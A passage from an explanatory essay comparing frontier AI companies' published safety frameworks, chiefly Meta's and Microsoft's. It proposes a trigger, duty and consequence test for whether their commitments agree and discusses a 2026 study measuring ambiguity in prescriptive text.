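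This effect is probably small in METR's December 2025 table. Ten of the twelve versions METR coded predate the Code's publication in July 2025, and all twelve predate SB 53 taking effect. Some companies may have anticipated the rules, but the rules did not yet bind them. The effect will be larger in any new edition, since six of the twelve companies had replaced their policies by September 2026.

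California's law also makes a "yes" more binding, because the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company that makes a promise the law doesn't require, such as a firm one to halt development, chooses to accept some of that risk, so the extra promise is better evidence of what it believes. But if the company has also signed the European Code, the same promise may only reflect its duties under the Code.

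### A three-part test

A stricter test of agreement compares three parts of each commitment:

- **Trigger:** would the same event or finding set off both commitments?
- **Strength of duty:** are both companies equally bound to act?
- **Consequence:** would both companies have to do much the same thing?

Two policies agree on an element only if all three parts match. Meta and Microsoft are a good test case because both have a "yes" for all nine elements. The table compares the three parts using the passages METR quotes from their policies. Both companies have since replaced those policies.

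| Element | Trigger | Duty | Consequence | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Different | Same | Different | Meta's top level depends on uniquely enabling a catastrophe; Microsoft's depends on how much a model helps |
| Model weight security | Different | Same | Different | At "high", Microsoft names attackers to stop; Meta mainly limits access |
| Deployment mitigations | Different | Same | Unclear | Both aim for a middle level of risk, but define it differently |
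| Halting deployment | Different | Same | Same | Meta withholds models at "high"; Microsoft pauses if it can't sufficiently mitigate a risk |
| Halting development | Different | Same | Same | Meta's trigger is tied to its list of catastrophic outcomes; Microsoft's is broader |
| Full capability elicitation | Same | Different | Different | Microsoft's tests include fine-tuning; Meta "seeks to account" for attackers' tools |
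| Timing of evaluations | Different | Same | Same | Microsoft also tests at least every six months |
| Accountability | Same | Same | Different | Senior managers approve releases at both; only Microsoft mentions internal audit and board oversight |
| Updating the policy | Different | Different | Different | Microsoft discusses changes every six months; Meta only expects to make some |

Meta and Microsoft don't fully agree on any of the nine elements, but their duties are equally firm on seven. The consequences match on three elements. They differ most on when to act, with matching triggers on only two.

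Those differences could lead to opposite decisions. If a model could fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour, it would reach Microsoft's "critical" level, and Microsoft would have to pause if it couldn't reduce the risk enough. Meta doesn't treat automated research as a danger in itself, so the same model might not cross any of Meta's thresholds.

Meta's and Microsoft's policies could lead to different decisions about a model that ran scams from start to finish. Meta lists widespread economic damage from such scams as a catastrophic outcome, so it would have to stop development if the model uniquely enabled them and it couldn't mitigate the risk. Microsoft's cyber thresholds, as METR quotes them, concern disruptive attacks and the exploitation of software flaws. Microsoft might still pause under its broader promise, but its thresholds wouldn't clearly require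 it to.

The test can count one difference several times. Security, mitigations and halting all depend on a company's thresholds, so if two companies define their thresholds differently, the triggers for those elements will usually differ too. Reporting the three parts separately is therefore more useful than counting full matches.

OpenAI's and Amazon's policies do pass the test on one element. Both companies promise to review their policies at least once a year and update them if necessary, so the trigger, duty and consequence all match. But SB 53 now requires large developers to do the same, so a match on this element in future policies may show only that the companies are following the law.

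### Different products may need different rules

Companies can agree about a danger and still have good reasons to adopt different rules. Users can remove a model's safeguards if the developer publishes its weights, so a developer planning to do this may need to withhold a model that another company could offer safely through its own servers. This could partly explain why Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, ruled out releasing any model at "high" risk. G42 says it may test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages, which would make little sense for a company whose models work only in English.

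A mismatch on the three-part test is therefore a reason to ask for an explanation, but it doesn't prove disagreement. For example, Meta may pay particular attention to scams because it runs social networks where scammers look for victims. It is harder to see why automated AI research would be a danger in Microsoft's models but not in Meta's.

### The same words can lead to different decisions

Even if two policies match on all three parts, people may apply them differently. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures ambiguity by how much readers disagree about what a text means for particular cases. Readers judge whether the text permits each case and whether it prohibits it, and the researchers combine the two answers. If *p* is the average judgement that the text permits the case, the disagreement score is 4*p*(1 − *p*). This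 is 0 when all readers firmly agree and 1 when they are evenly split. A text's overall score is the average across all cases.

Microsoft's promise to pause if it finds "a risk we cannot sufficiently mitigate" passes a test for firm wording because it uses the word "will", but it leaves the meaning of "sufficiently" open. If 30 lawyers were asked whether the promise permits Microsoft to continue after a worrying test result, and 12 said yes and 18 said no, the score for that case would be 4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.

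Dong and colleagues also show that decisive wording can mislead. They constructed 20 texts, modelled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, whose apparent clarity didn't match how much simulated readers disagreed about them. Language models asked to rate the texts' ambiguity directly ranked them in nearly the reverse order of the readers' disagreement. Because the researchers designed the texts to produce this failure, the result shows that it can happen, but not how often.

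Their evidence from real readers is more limited. They asked people to apply 20 university speech policies to 20 real campus controversies, with 30 people judging each policy. The scores from simulated readers correlated only moderately (0.48) with those from people. They also cite research in which different executors of the same AI constitution (a set of written principles for a model) agreed only 73% of the time. None of this work tested company safety policies.

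Vague wording lets a rule adapt to new technology and may help people who share a goal postpone arguments about the details. Dong and colleagues looked for signs of this in four sets of online public discussions in Taiwan and Austria, but found no reliable tendency for more ambiguous statements to win support from opposing groups. Companies negotiating shared commitments might behave differently from members of the public voting on statements.

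Their method could be adapted to compare safety policies. The same group of lawyers and engineers could read Meta's and Microsoft's policies and decide what each company would have to do in, say, 20 realistic cases. If the readers largely agreed about each policy and reached the same verdict for both companies, that would be good evidence that the policies agree in substance. If they agreed about each policy but reached different verdicts for the two companies, the policies would differ in substance. If they were split over what either policy required, the wording would be too unclear to tell.
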